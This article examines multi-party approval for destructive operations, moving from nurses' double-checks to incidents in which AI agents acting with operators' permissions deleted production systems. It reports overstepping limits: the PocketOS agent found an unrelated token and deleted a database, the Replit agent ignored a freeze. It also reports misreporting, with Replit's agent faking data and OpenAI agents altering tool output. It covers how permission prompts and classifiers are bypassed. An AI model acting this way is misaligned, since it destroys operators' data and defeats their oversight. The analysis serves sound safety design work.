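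The weaker studies can mislead because of how they counted errors. A 1992 trial covered 129,234 doses on wards for elderly patients and recorded 2.98 errors per thousand doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, a reduction of 29%. But the researchers relied on charts and voluntary reports. Studies using more thorough methods typically find errors in 20% to 25% of doses, so the trial probably missed most errors. In a later trial with insulin, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group. This difference in counting would make double checks look better even if they had no effect.

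Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. They also cited a study of 12 rural hospitals in which 9 of 10 errors reached the patient with a double check, 16 of 23 with a single check, and 4 of 12 when nurses scanned barcodes. These numbers are small, but they fit the earlier argument for letting software make any comparison it can.

Nurses also often don't perform the check as the policy describes. At one children's hospital in the review, they followed 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the second nurse checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. That step takes the most thought and is probably where a second person would be most useful.

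Johanna Westbrook, who studies patient safety at Macquarie University in Australia, led a larger observational study at another children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses through more than 5,100 doses (Westbrook, 2026, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*). Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses performed one for only 1% of those, and for 93% they shared information as they checked. Where the policy required double checks, the checks made no detectable difference to the number or severity of errors.

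The results were better when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. Observers found 29 errors per 100 of these doses, compared with 37 when a nurse worked alone. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for optional checks, perhaps because some were unsure. A production team could let engineers ask for approval of any command that worries them, in addition to requiring it for a fixed list of commands.

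### What independent checks achieved

Nurses so rarely check independently on real wards that researchers had to test the method in a simulation. For *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (2026), Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and planted errors in the drugs they were preparing. Each nurse worked with both single checks and independent double checks, in random order, and the study included 640 opportunities to detect an error. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%.

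A single check missed 33.7% of errors and a double check missed 22.3%, so the second nurse caught roughly one in three of the errors that a single check would have missed (d is about 34%). If the two nurses' misses had been independent, only 0.337² = 11.4% of errors would have gone undetected. The observed 22.3% corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.49.

The average hides a large difference between groups:

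| Nurses | Single check caught | Double check caught | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 34% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 52% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | None |

For experienced nurses, the guess that a second person catches half of the errors was about right. For the others, the double check did slightly worse than the single check, though that difference could be due to chance. The model cannot produce such a result if m stays the same, because a second person can only add to what the first one catches. But a double check can do worse if people check less carefully when they know somebody else will check too, which psychologists call social loafing. The trial found evidence of this: early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

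Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This must refer to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs as a whole caught more errors.

Social loafing could weaken multi-party approval too, because requesters may take less care if a colleague will read the command. If requesters make 50% more mistakes as a result, and approvers catch a third of all mistakes, as many wrong commands will run as before. The approvals will then add work without reducing slips, though they will still give some protection against thieves and insiders.

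The double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs. Westbrook estimates that second checks used about 300 nursing hours a day at one hospital, and that patients sometimes waited longer for pain relief while a nurse looked for a colleague. Westbrook wants hospitals to let nurses decide when they need a double check instead of requiring one, and cites an American intensive care unit that dropped the requirement. The unit saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay over 40 months and 4,417 children. But it counted only the errors that staff reported, and a nurse working alone has no colleague present to notice an error.

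The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, disagrees with abandoning the checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, its reply to the 2020 review, ISMP accepted that good studies were scarce but still supported selective use. In *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, it concedes that a double check is a weak safeguard, especially on its own, and that hospitals often add one as a quick fix for a badly designed process. Both sides agree that hospitals should not double-check everything, but they differ over whether a short list of compulsory checks is worth keeping. The simulation gives some support to such a list if experienced people do the checking.

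A five-year British research programme that began in January 2025 may help settle the question. It aims to design a safe way for one nurse to check drugs alone, and includes a trial on real wards and an estimate of cost-effectiveness (Halligan, 2025).

### From wards to production systems

Approvers of destructive operations have some advantages over nurses. They usually get the request on their own computer, away from the requester, which makes it easier to check separately. They also have less to check. The hospital that spent 300 hours a day on second checks gave more than 3,000 doses a day, whereas a well-designed approval rule might produce a few requests a week.

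Nurses often skip second checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and identified several reasons, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded drug rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. An enforcement point prevents engineers from skipping the approval, but it can't prevent a busy approver from clicking "approve" without reading the request. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently.

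Nurses can compare the syringe with a doctor's written order, but an approver often has only the requester's explanation. If an engineer wrongly believes that nobody uses a volume and writes "unused volume" in the request, the approver has nothing to check that against. The company could supply an independent reference, such as a list of the programs that read from the volume in the past month or a note from the team that owns the data.

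The system could also hide the requester's target at first. The approver would read the ticket, look up which volume it refers to, and enter that volume's identifier. The system would accept the approval only if the identifier matched the requester's target. This would take longer than clicking a button, but it would prevent the approver from copying the requester's answer.

Catch rates also depend on the kind of error, so a single value of d from a hospital study can't cover every kind. All the double-checking pairs in the smaller simulation caught the wrong drug, but two-thirds missed the wrong dose. Similarly, an approver will probably notice a command aimed at db1 when the ticket refers to db2, but is less likely to notice that a wildcard matches thirty volumes instead of three.

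A company can measure its own catch rate by planting errors, as the nursing researchers did. It would occasionally submit a wrong request, with the executor set to refuse it even if somebody approves it. If approvers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 35% and 65%. Staff should know that such tests happen, which may also make them more attentive.

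Planting errors in requests is a better way to measure how often approvers catch them than counting refusals. If one request in a thousand is wrong, the chance that 500 requests in a row include no wrong ones is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so an approver who has accepted all 500 may never have had an error to catch.

### Atlassian: a review of the wrong part

In April 2022, a script at Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites after a colleague had reviewed it. According to Atlassian, the review followed the company's standard process, as did a test in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

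The staging test could not have revealed the mistake, because the identifiers in the list didn't exist in staging. The first run, on 30 sites, had used a different list. So Atlassian had checked the script three times without ever checking the faulty list. A second or third reviewer following the same process would have been little help, because it directed everyone's attention to the script.

One team supplied the identifiers and another ran the script, so each could reasonably have believed that the other had checked the identifiers. Atlassian's monitoring didn't raise an alarm, because the script deleted the sites through a normal procedure.

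Atlassian responded by blocking bulk site deletions until it had made changes. It planned to standardise or automate the review of deletions, test each kind of deletion on its own sites first, and require a tested way to reverse it. By November 2022, Atlassian had also restricted the power to delete to the services that needed it. These changes rely much less on one reviewer noticing that a long identifier is the wrong type.

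### Bybit: a false display

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its executives gave every required approval. This is the clearest example of r = 1. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

*A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes a transfer that Bybit's chief executive and two other executives all had to approve. Attackers had tampered with the outside software that Bybit used for approvals, so it displayed a routine transfer. The executives believed they were moving money between the company's own accounts, but their signatures authorised a different transfer that gave the attackers control of the account.

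The quorum did not stop the attackers because they did not have to take over any approver's account. The earlier calculation of how a larger quorum reduces an attacker's chances applies only if the attacker must compromise the approvers one by one. If the attacker controls what all the approvers see, adding more approvers does not make them harder to deceive.

The approvers had another source of information in the separate hardware devices they used to sign, but according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they did not verify the full details on those devices. Such a device helps only if it shows the action in a form people can understand and they routinely read it.

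The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests simulating each transfer before signing, to show employees where the money will go, and checking the transfer outside the approval software. It also recommends delaying large withdrawals, which would have given Bybit time to notice the theft and freeze the funds. The equivalents for deleting a storage volume are a dry run and a recycle bin. The storage system produces the dry run because an attacker who controls the approval program can falsify any preview that program generates.

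### Refusing a colleague

An approver who notices a problem still has to refuse the request. If approvers notice half of the wrong requests but refuse only 60% of those, they catch 30% of the wrong requests. This is why Barrett and colleagues at Google insist that people be able to say no.

Hospitals have the same difficulty. Koyama and colleagues report that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one's mistake, and that researchers saw this happen in the simulation with 43 pairs. A checker's opinion of the other nurse's experience can also affect how closely they check.

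Some of the pressure to approve comes from how a company arranges approvals. If requesters can choose their approver, they will tend to choose whoever says yes fastest. The system could instead assign an approver from the eligible group, preferably not someone who reports to the requester. It could also let an approver pass a request to the security team without giving a reason, which is easier than rejecting a manager's request.

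Outsiders can face pressure too. Barrett and colleagues point out that an external auditor who reviews access logs may want the company to hire them again. They also warn that reviews can become rubber stamps unless the organisation's culture supports them. Managers can help by thanking people for refusals, including mistaken ones. If a manager scolds an engineer for delaying a harmless deletion, the engineer will be slower to question the next one.

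### Change boards and peer approval

The best-known evidence against approvals in software comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys technology organisations about how they deliver software. *Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reports that teams that needed approval from a manager or a change advisory board delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed just as often as other teams'. The book concludes that external approval was worse than having no approval process at all.

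Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a related finding that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. These are correlations from surveys, and some organisations may have set up a board because their changes kept failing. Still, if boards caught many errors, the failure rate should show some sign of it.

The detection model suggests why a board member from another department might not catch many errors. They are unlikely to share the team's assumptions, so r may be low. But if they don't know the system, they may miss, say, 90% of errors even when they are fully independent. A teammate understands the command better but is more likely to share the requester's beliefs. The best approver is probably an engineer who knows the system and hasn't been working on the problem.

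DORA's research does support some forms of approval. Forsgren and colleagues recommended peer review combined with automated tests that reject bad changes, and DORA's *Streamlining change approval* gives the same advice, based on its 2019 research. Multi-party approval of a narrow action is closer to peer review than to a board's approval of a plan, because a colleague sees the exact command and its target shortly before it runs.

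The failure rate that DORA used also barely reflects rare disasters. If a company makes 10,000 changes a year and 500 of them fail, preventing one ruinous deletion reduces its failure rate from 5% to 4.99%. No survey would detect that difference, even though preventing the deletion might save the company. A failure rate doesn't show whether approval stops thieves and insiders either.

But the findings are a good reason to keep approvals few and quick. AWS's *Design adaptive approval workflows without compromising safety* advises companies to take risk into account, automate approvals where they can, and measure how long each stage takes. A company that sends every change through the same queue will get the delays DORA found, even if the approvers are peers.

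DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI-assisted programming describes a temporary drop in productivity when companies adopt the tools. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) lists the causes DORA identified, including the strain on testing and approval systems built for less code. Another is the "verification tax", which Kodus' *DORA 2026* explains as the extra work of checking that AI-generated code is reliable, secure and suited to the rest of the system.

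*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* argues that this cost will not fall unless companies redesign their reviews, which still assume that the person submitting the code wrote it. That assumption also matters for the catch rate. Engineers have at least thought about each line of a change they wrote themselves, but they may have read an AI's work only briefly before submitting it, so the reviewer may be the first person to check it properly.

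## When an AI agent acts with its operator's permissions

The easiest way to give an AI agent access to a system is to let it use the access its operator already has. The agent runs on the engineer's computer, where the engineer is already logged in, and sends commands with the engineer's password or token (a string of characters that lets a program log in). The storage service checks that the token belongs to the engineer and applies the engineer's permissions. This check doesn't distinguish commands written by a person from those written by a program.

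An agent that acts with its operator's permissions also inherits every exemption the operator has from approval rules. If an engineer may delete a volume without approval, so may any agent the engineer starts. An engineer who starts ten agents gives ten programs the power to delete the volume, but the company's access list still shows one name. A company can avoid this by giving agents separate accounts with fewer permissions.

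Agents that use people's accounts can satisfy a two-person rule without any person taking part. Suppose an engineer needs one colleague's approval to delete a volume. The engineer's agent submits the request from the engineer's account, and the colleague's agent, which handles routine notifications, approves it from the colleague's account. The executor checks that the two accounts differ and deletes the volume, though nobody has read the request. Emailing the colleague a code won't prevent this if the colleague's agent can read the email. A single agent could both request and approve the deletion on a computer that holds the logins for an engineer's everyday account and a separate administrator account.

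AI agents damaged systems at Replit, AWS and PocketOS in 2025 and 2026. These failures were simpler, because no system required a second person's approval.

### Telling an agent to ask first

Many operators tell their agents to ask before doing anything destructive. The model receives this instruction as text, along with the task, the files it opens and the output of its tools. It usually complies, but when it doesn't, the command still reaches the storage service, so the instruction is not an enforcement point.

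An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much bigger, and there the agent started deleting emails, apparently because the software dropped the instruction when it condensed the material to fit the model's working memory. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete, the mail server would have rejected the deletions.

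A permission prompt is a stronger control than an instruction to the model, because the software around the model holds the command until the operator approves it. But the prompt covers only commands that pass through that software, and operators can often switch it off.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a web service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out the service. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in production was supposed to change. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

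The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) mentions a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. But these were only instructions to the agent, which had enough permission to erase the production database. In practice the freeze was also only an instruction, because it didn't block the command. Even if the agent had asked for permission, its operator would have been the only approver.

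The agent also gave Lemkin false information. According to SFist, Lemkin said the agent had fabricated reports and user data and had claimed that recovery was impossible. But The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

An agent that can wrongly describe a deletion as permanent can also wrongly describe one as harmless, which could mislead an approver who relies on its explanation.

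### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, part of AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, stopped working after engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported on the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report and Amazon's response, and Amazon also published a rebuttal. The two sides differ on most points:

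| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief, "extremely limited" event in one of two regions in mainland China, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Part played by AI | AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions | A coincidence: the same thing could happen with any tool, or by hand |
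| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro by default asks its user before taking any action |
| Second incident | Employees confirmed one involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | It did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and the claim that it affected AWS is "entirely false" |

Neither account disputes that the engineer had broader permissions than AWS intended, or that Kiro was involved. If the Financial Times is right about the missing approval, AWS had a two-person rule but didn't enforce it for these engineers, or for the agent acting with their permissions.

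Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, much as a developer deleted production data in AWS's 2012 load-balancer outage. But the agent may still have made a difference. An engineer working alone might have chosen a smaller repair, and neither account shows whether one would have.

Kiro's default prompt goes to the engineer using Kiro, so it would not have involved a second person. Users can also configure which actions Kiro may take. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention".

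Amazon afterwards introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. This restores a check by a second person, but the wording suggests that the reviewer approves access rather than each action. If so, a colleague could approve an hour of production access for an engineer without knowing that an agent will use it or that the agent will delete an environment.

### PocketOS, April 2026

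PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database during a routine task in staging. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, describes the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

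The agent tried to fix a mismatched login credential by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for any command, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one deletion command, and nine seconds later the production data and the backups stored on the same volume were gone.

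PocketOS's approval rules were in the agent's instructions. One of them prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Read literally, this rule didn't cover the deletion, which the agent sent to Railway as a web request. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice and that the systems receiving the commands have to enforce the rules.

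The agent used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, and the API lacked a safeguard that the website had. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted the volume immediately. A Railway employee explained the same difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Because agents tend to use the API, the safeguard mostly protected human users.

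Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that customers could not restrict them. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but that this one covered the whole account and Railway's website hadn't made the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have kept the agent away from production, but such a limit only controls where a token works. Crane also wanted to control what a token can do, so that one for web domains could never delete a volume.

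Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, both companies confirmed to ABC (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway also changed the API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and delayed the deletion of backups too. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the accident, so the new delay would have left ample time to undo the deletion, even if nobody had been required to approve it.

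Requiring a second person's approval would also have stopped this agent, unless the token it found could be used to give that approval. Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or replying to a text message or email. An agent can type the name as easily as a person can, so that would not be enough. A text message or email works only if the agent has no access to the phone or mailbox.

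### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026, which some press reports linked to AI. Unlike the other cases, these outages involved changes to code and settings, and nobody has reported that an agent used an engineer's permissions to delete anything.

NDTV describes two of the outages, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. NDTV attributes this partly to Amazon's AI assistant, Q. On 5 March, Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change to production without the formal documentation and approval process.

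According to the same documents, Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure directly affects customers. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

Amazon disputes much of the coverage. It says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that AI-written code caused none of the outages and that the company introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, Amazon also denies that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's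 consent for every AI-assisted change. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's finding that a document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents until someone removed the reference before the meeting.

In its correction, Amazon denied only that it had a special rule for engineers who use AI. The two-reviewer rule applies to everyone who changes a critical system, so it is consistent with that denial.

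The outage of 5 March is the more useful one for judging approvals, and it doesn't depend on AI. Amazon already had an approval process, but an engineer could put a change into production without it. Requiring a second reviewer wouldn't stop a change that no reviewer sees. In the wiki case, reviewers might have found the engineer's change reasonable unless they also checked where the advice came from.

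### An experiment on exceeding authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents do things their users did not authorise. It starts from 44 real cases in which an agent overstepped, taken from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research. For each case, it sets out the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions lay outside the instruction. In one case, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the correct fix, but also posted the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

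Zhang and colleagues then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation to produce 286 tasks. They ran each task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged whether the agent had overstepped, and agreed with a human judge in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

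The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions possible. For instance, an agent might be able to delete files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. An agent that has its operator's permissions and no enforcement point is in the same situation. In the study, the agent could always finish the task without overstepping, and it could consult a simulated user at any time.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Some comparisons within the experiment were:

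| Runs compared | Share in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action would or would not do direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the material, or ordinary pressures | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent did or did not consult the user before finishing | 14.0% or 21.6% |

More reasoning made no difference overall, and the difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance. Agents overstepped their bounds even in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. One agent, asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace, searched outside it and read a private finance file. The agent at PocketOS found its token through a similar search.

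Two of the pressures in the experiment are especially relevant to approvals. In one, the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, as happens whenever an engineer's agent has to wait for a colleague's approval. In the other, somebody plants a forged policy or approval in the material that the agent reads. The agent may treat the forgery as genuine, but it would not affect an enforcement point that keeps its own record of approvals. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to go further than anyone intended.

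Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, but they may have been more cautious anyway, so the lower rate doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping. They still overstepped in about one run in seven. The study counted any question to the user as consultation, so an agent could ask about one step and take another without asking. The simulated user was also an ideal approver who always answered, never got tired and refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed.

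Zhang and colleagues built every task around a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong, and limited each run to about five minutes, so the 19.2% figure doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday work. Only 32 of the 286 tasks concerned software development, and most of the unauthorised actions were nothing like deleting a database. The experiment does show that telling an agent what to do, or giving it a more capable model, doesn't reliably keep it from taking other actions its permissions allow.

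### What the incidents cannot show

Accident reports are almost no use for measuring how often approval works, because nobody writes an article when a colleague refuses an agent's request to delete a volume. If approvers stopped 99 wrong deletions and missed one, the public would hear only about the one they missed.

The reports also can't show whether agents are more dangerous than people. People caused similar damage at GitLab, AWS and Atlassian without any agent. A fair comparison would need the number of tasks each performed with the same permissions. If agents carried out ten times as many production tasks as people and caused five times as many accidents, their accident rate would be half as high. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statements give no figures. Zhang and colleagues didn't test people on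 their tasks.

Most of the accounts also come from people and companies with something at stake. Crane had lost data and was considering legal action, Railway wants to keep its customers, and Amazon sells Kiro. The agents' own explanations are even weaker evidence. When asked, Crane's agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model can generate such an explanation whether or not it describes the actual cause.

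*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's own account as insufficient to settle an insurance claim. It cites an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed, agents had altered their tools' output.

Even an accurate log may not show whether anyone approved an action, because many agents record the user's consent only as part of a conversation. Hua and colleagues built a program that checks agents' logs for rule violations. In tests, it detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When they changed the agents' software to record approvals and other security details in a fixed format, the share rose to 79.8%. If a company kept such records for both people and agents, including refused requests, it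 could begin to measure how often approval works and whether people or agents make more mistakes.

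## How well people approve the actions of AI agents

Researchers can plant dangerous requests to measure how often approvers stop an agent, which accident reports can't show. Several studies did this in 2026, mostly with permission prompts, which ask a person to approve actions while the agent works. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems on the market. The only approver is usually the operator, so the planted-request studies measure how well one person judges an agent's request and give only indirect evidence of what a second person would add.

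### Anthropic's test

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test, run by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

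Anthropic compared the testers with its classifier, an AI model that checks each command before it runs and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
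|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 5% of the commands that got past the classifier, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who got through many prompts may have been less careful from the start. The drop is still consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in an approver's attention as requests accumulate. But fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

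People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither number measures how well people review the prompts, because most commands are harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users read plans more closely than commands. This is plausible, since a plan describes the work in ordinary language. But users may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the rejection rates for plans and commands don't measure the same thing.

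Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, about half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered programs that can run almost anything, such as the Python interpreter. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off altogether.

### How far to trust the result

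Anthropic makes the classifier and published these figures when it announced that the classifier would replace permission prompts as the default for most customers, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. Willison (2026), a blogger who comments on AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But he notes that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

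The testers also had little to lose, so they had less reason to read the command than an engineer whose company's database is at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

The choice of clearly dangerous commands probably helped the classifier. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. According to Anthropic, in these misses the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A careful operator has an advantage over the classifier in such cases because they know what they meant by the instruction. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

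### What extra approvers would add

Each prompt in the test had one approver, so the results don't measure how well a quorum would do. If approvers judge independently and each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, two would catch an estimated 25% (1 − 0.864²), and it would take 16 to reach the classifier's 89%.

Approvers who share habits would do worse. Suppose everyone copies the first person's verdict in half of all cases:

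| Approvers | Caught if they judge independently | Caught if they copy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 5 | 52% | 33% |
| 16 | 90% | 52% |

With this much copying, no number of approvers could catch more than 57%.

A company would gain more by making the request clearer than by adding approvers. If this raised one approver's catch rate from 13.6% to 50%, it would help about as much as adding four independent approvers, without taking up their time.

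Sending fewer requests should also help if attention does fall as sessions get longer. With the error rate and loss assumed earlier for an unprotected volume, an approver who catches 13.6% of the wrong requests saves an average of $272 per request, more than the $100 cost of asking. An approver who has already answered 50 prompts and catches only 5% saves an average of $100, which just covers that cost.

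A second person is still needed to guard against a dishonest operator, but a colleague who approved requests as readily as these testers did would let through about 86% of requests from a thief or an insider.

### Rare and obvious deletions

People may pay more attention to a deletion request that arrives twice a month, with a clear warning, than to one dangerous command in a long series of routine ones. Anthropic didn't test this, and the other evidence is weak.

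scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 409,000 decisions, players missed a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to erase everything on the machine. However, players knew that they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Players also refused a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time, so some of their success came from distrusting anything that deletes.

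Developers say they treat deletions more cautiously. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete an entire drive, preferred to do any justified deletion by hand.

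### What developers say and do

Only 47.7% of the practitioners in that survey said they read permission requests carefully. About a third said they skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because people were describing themselves.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including running destructive commands and changing production settings. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully read the code that agents write and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully will also review an agent's actions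 carefully before approving them.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that warning staff about such problems will be enough to make them review actions closely, though it doesn't show that hearing about problems makes people careless.

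Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

These are all self-reports from people who volunteered for surveys. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked what reviewers did over seven months. It covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people. Between the first and second half of each person's reviewing period, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

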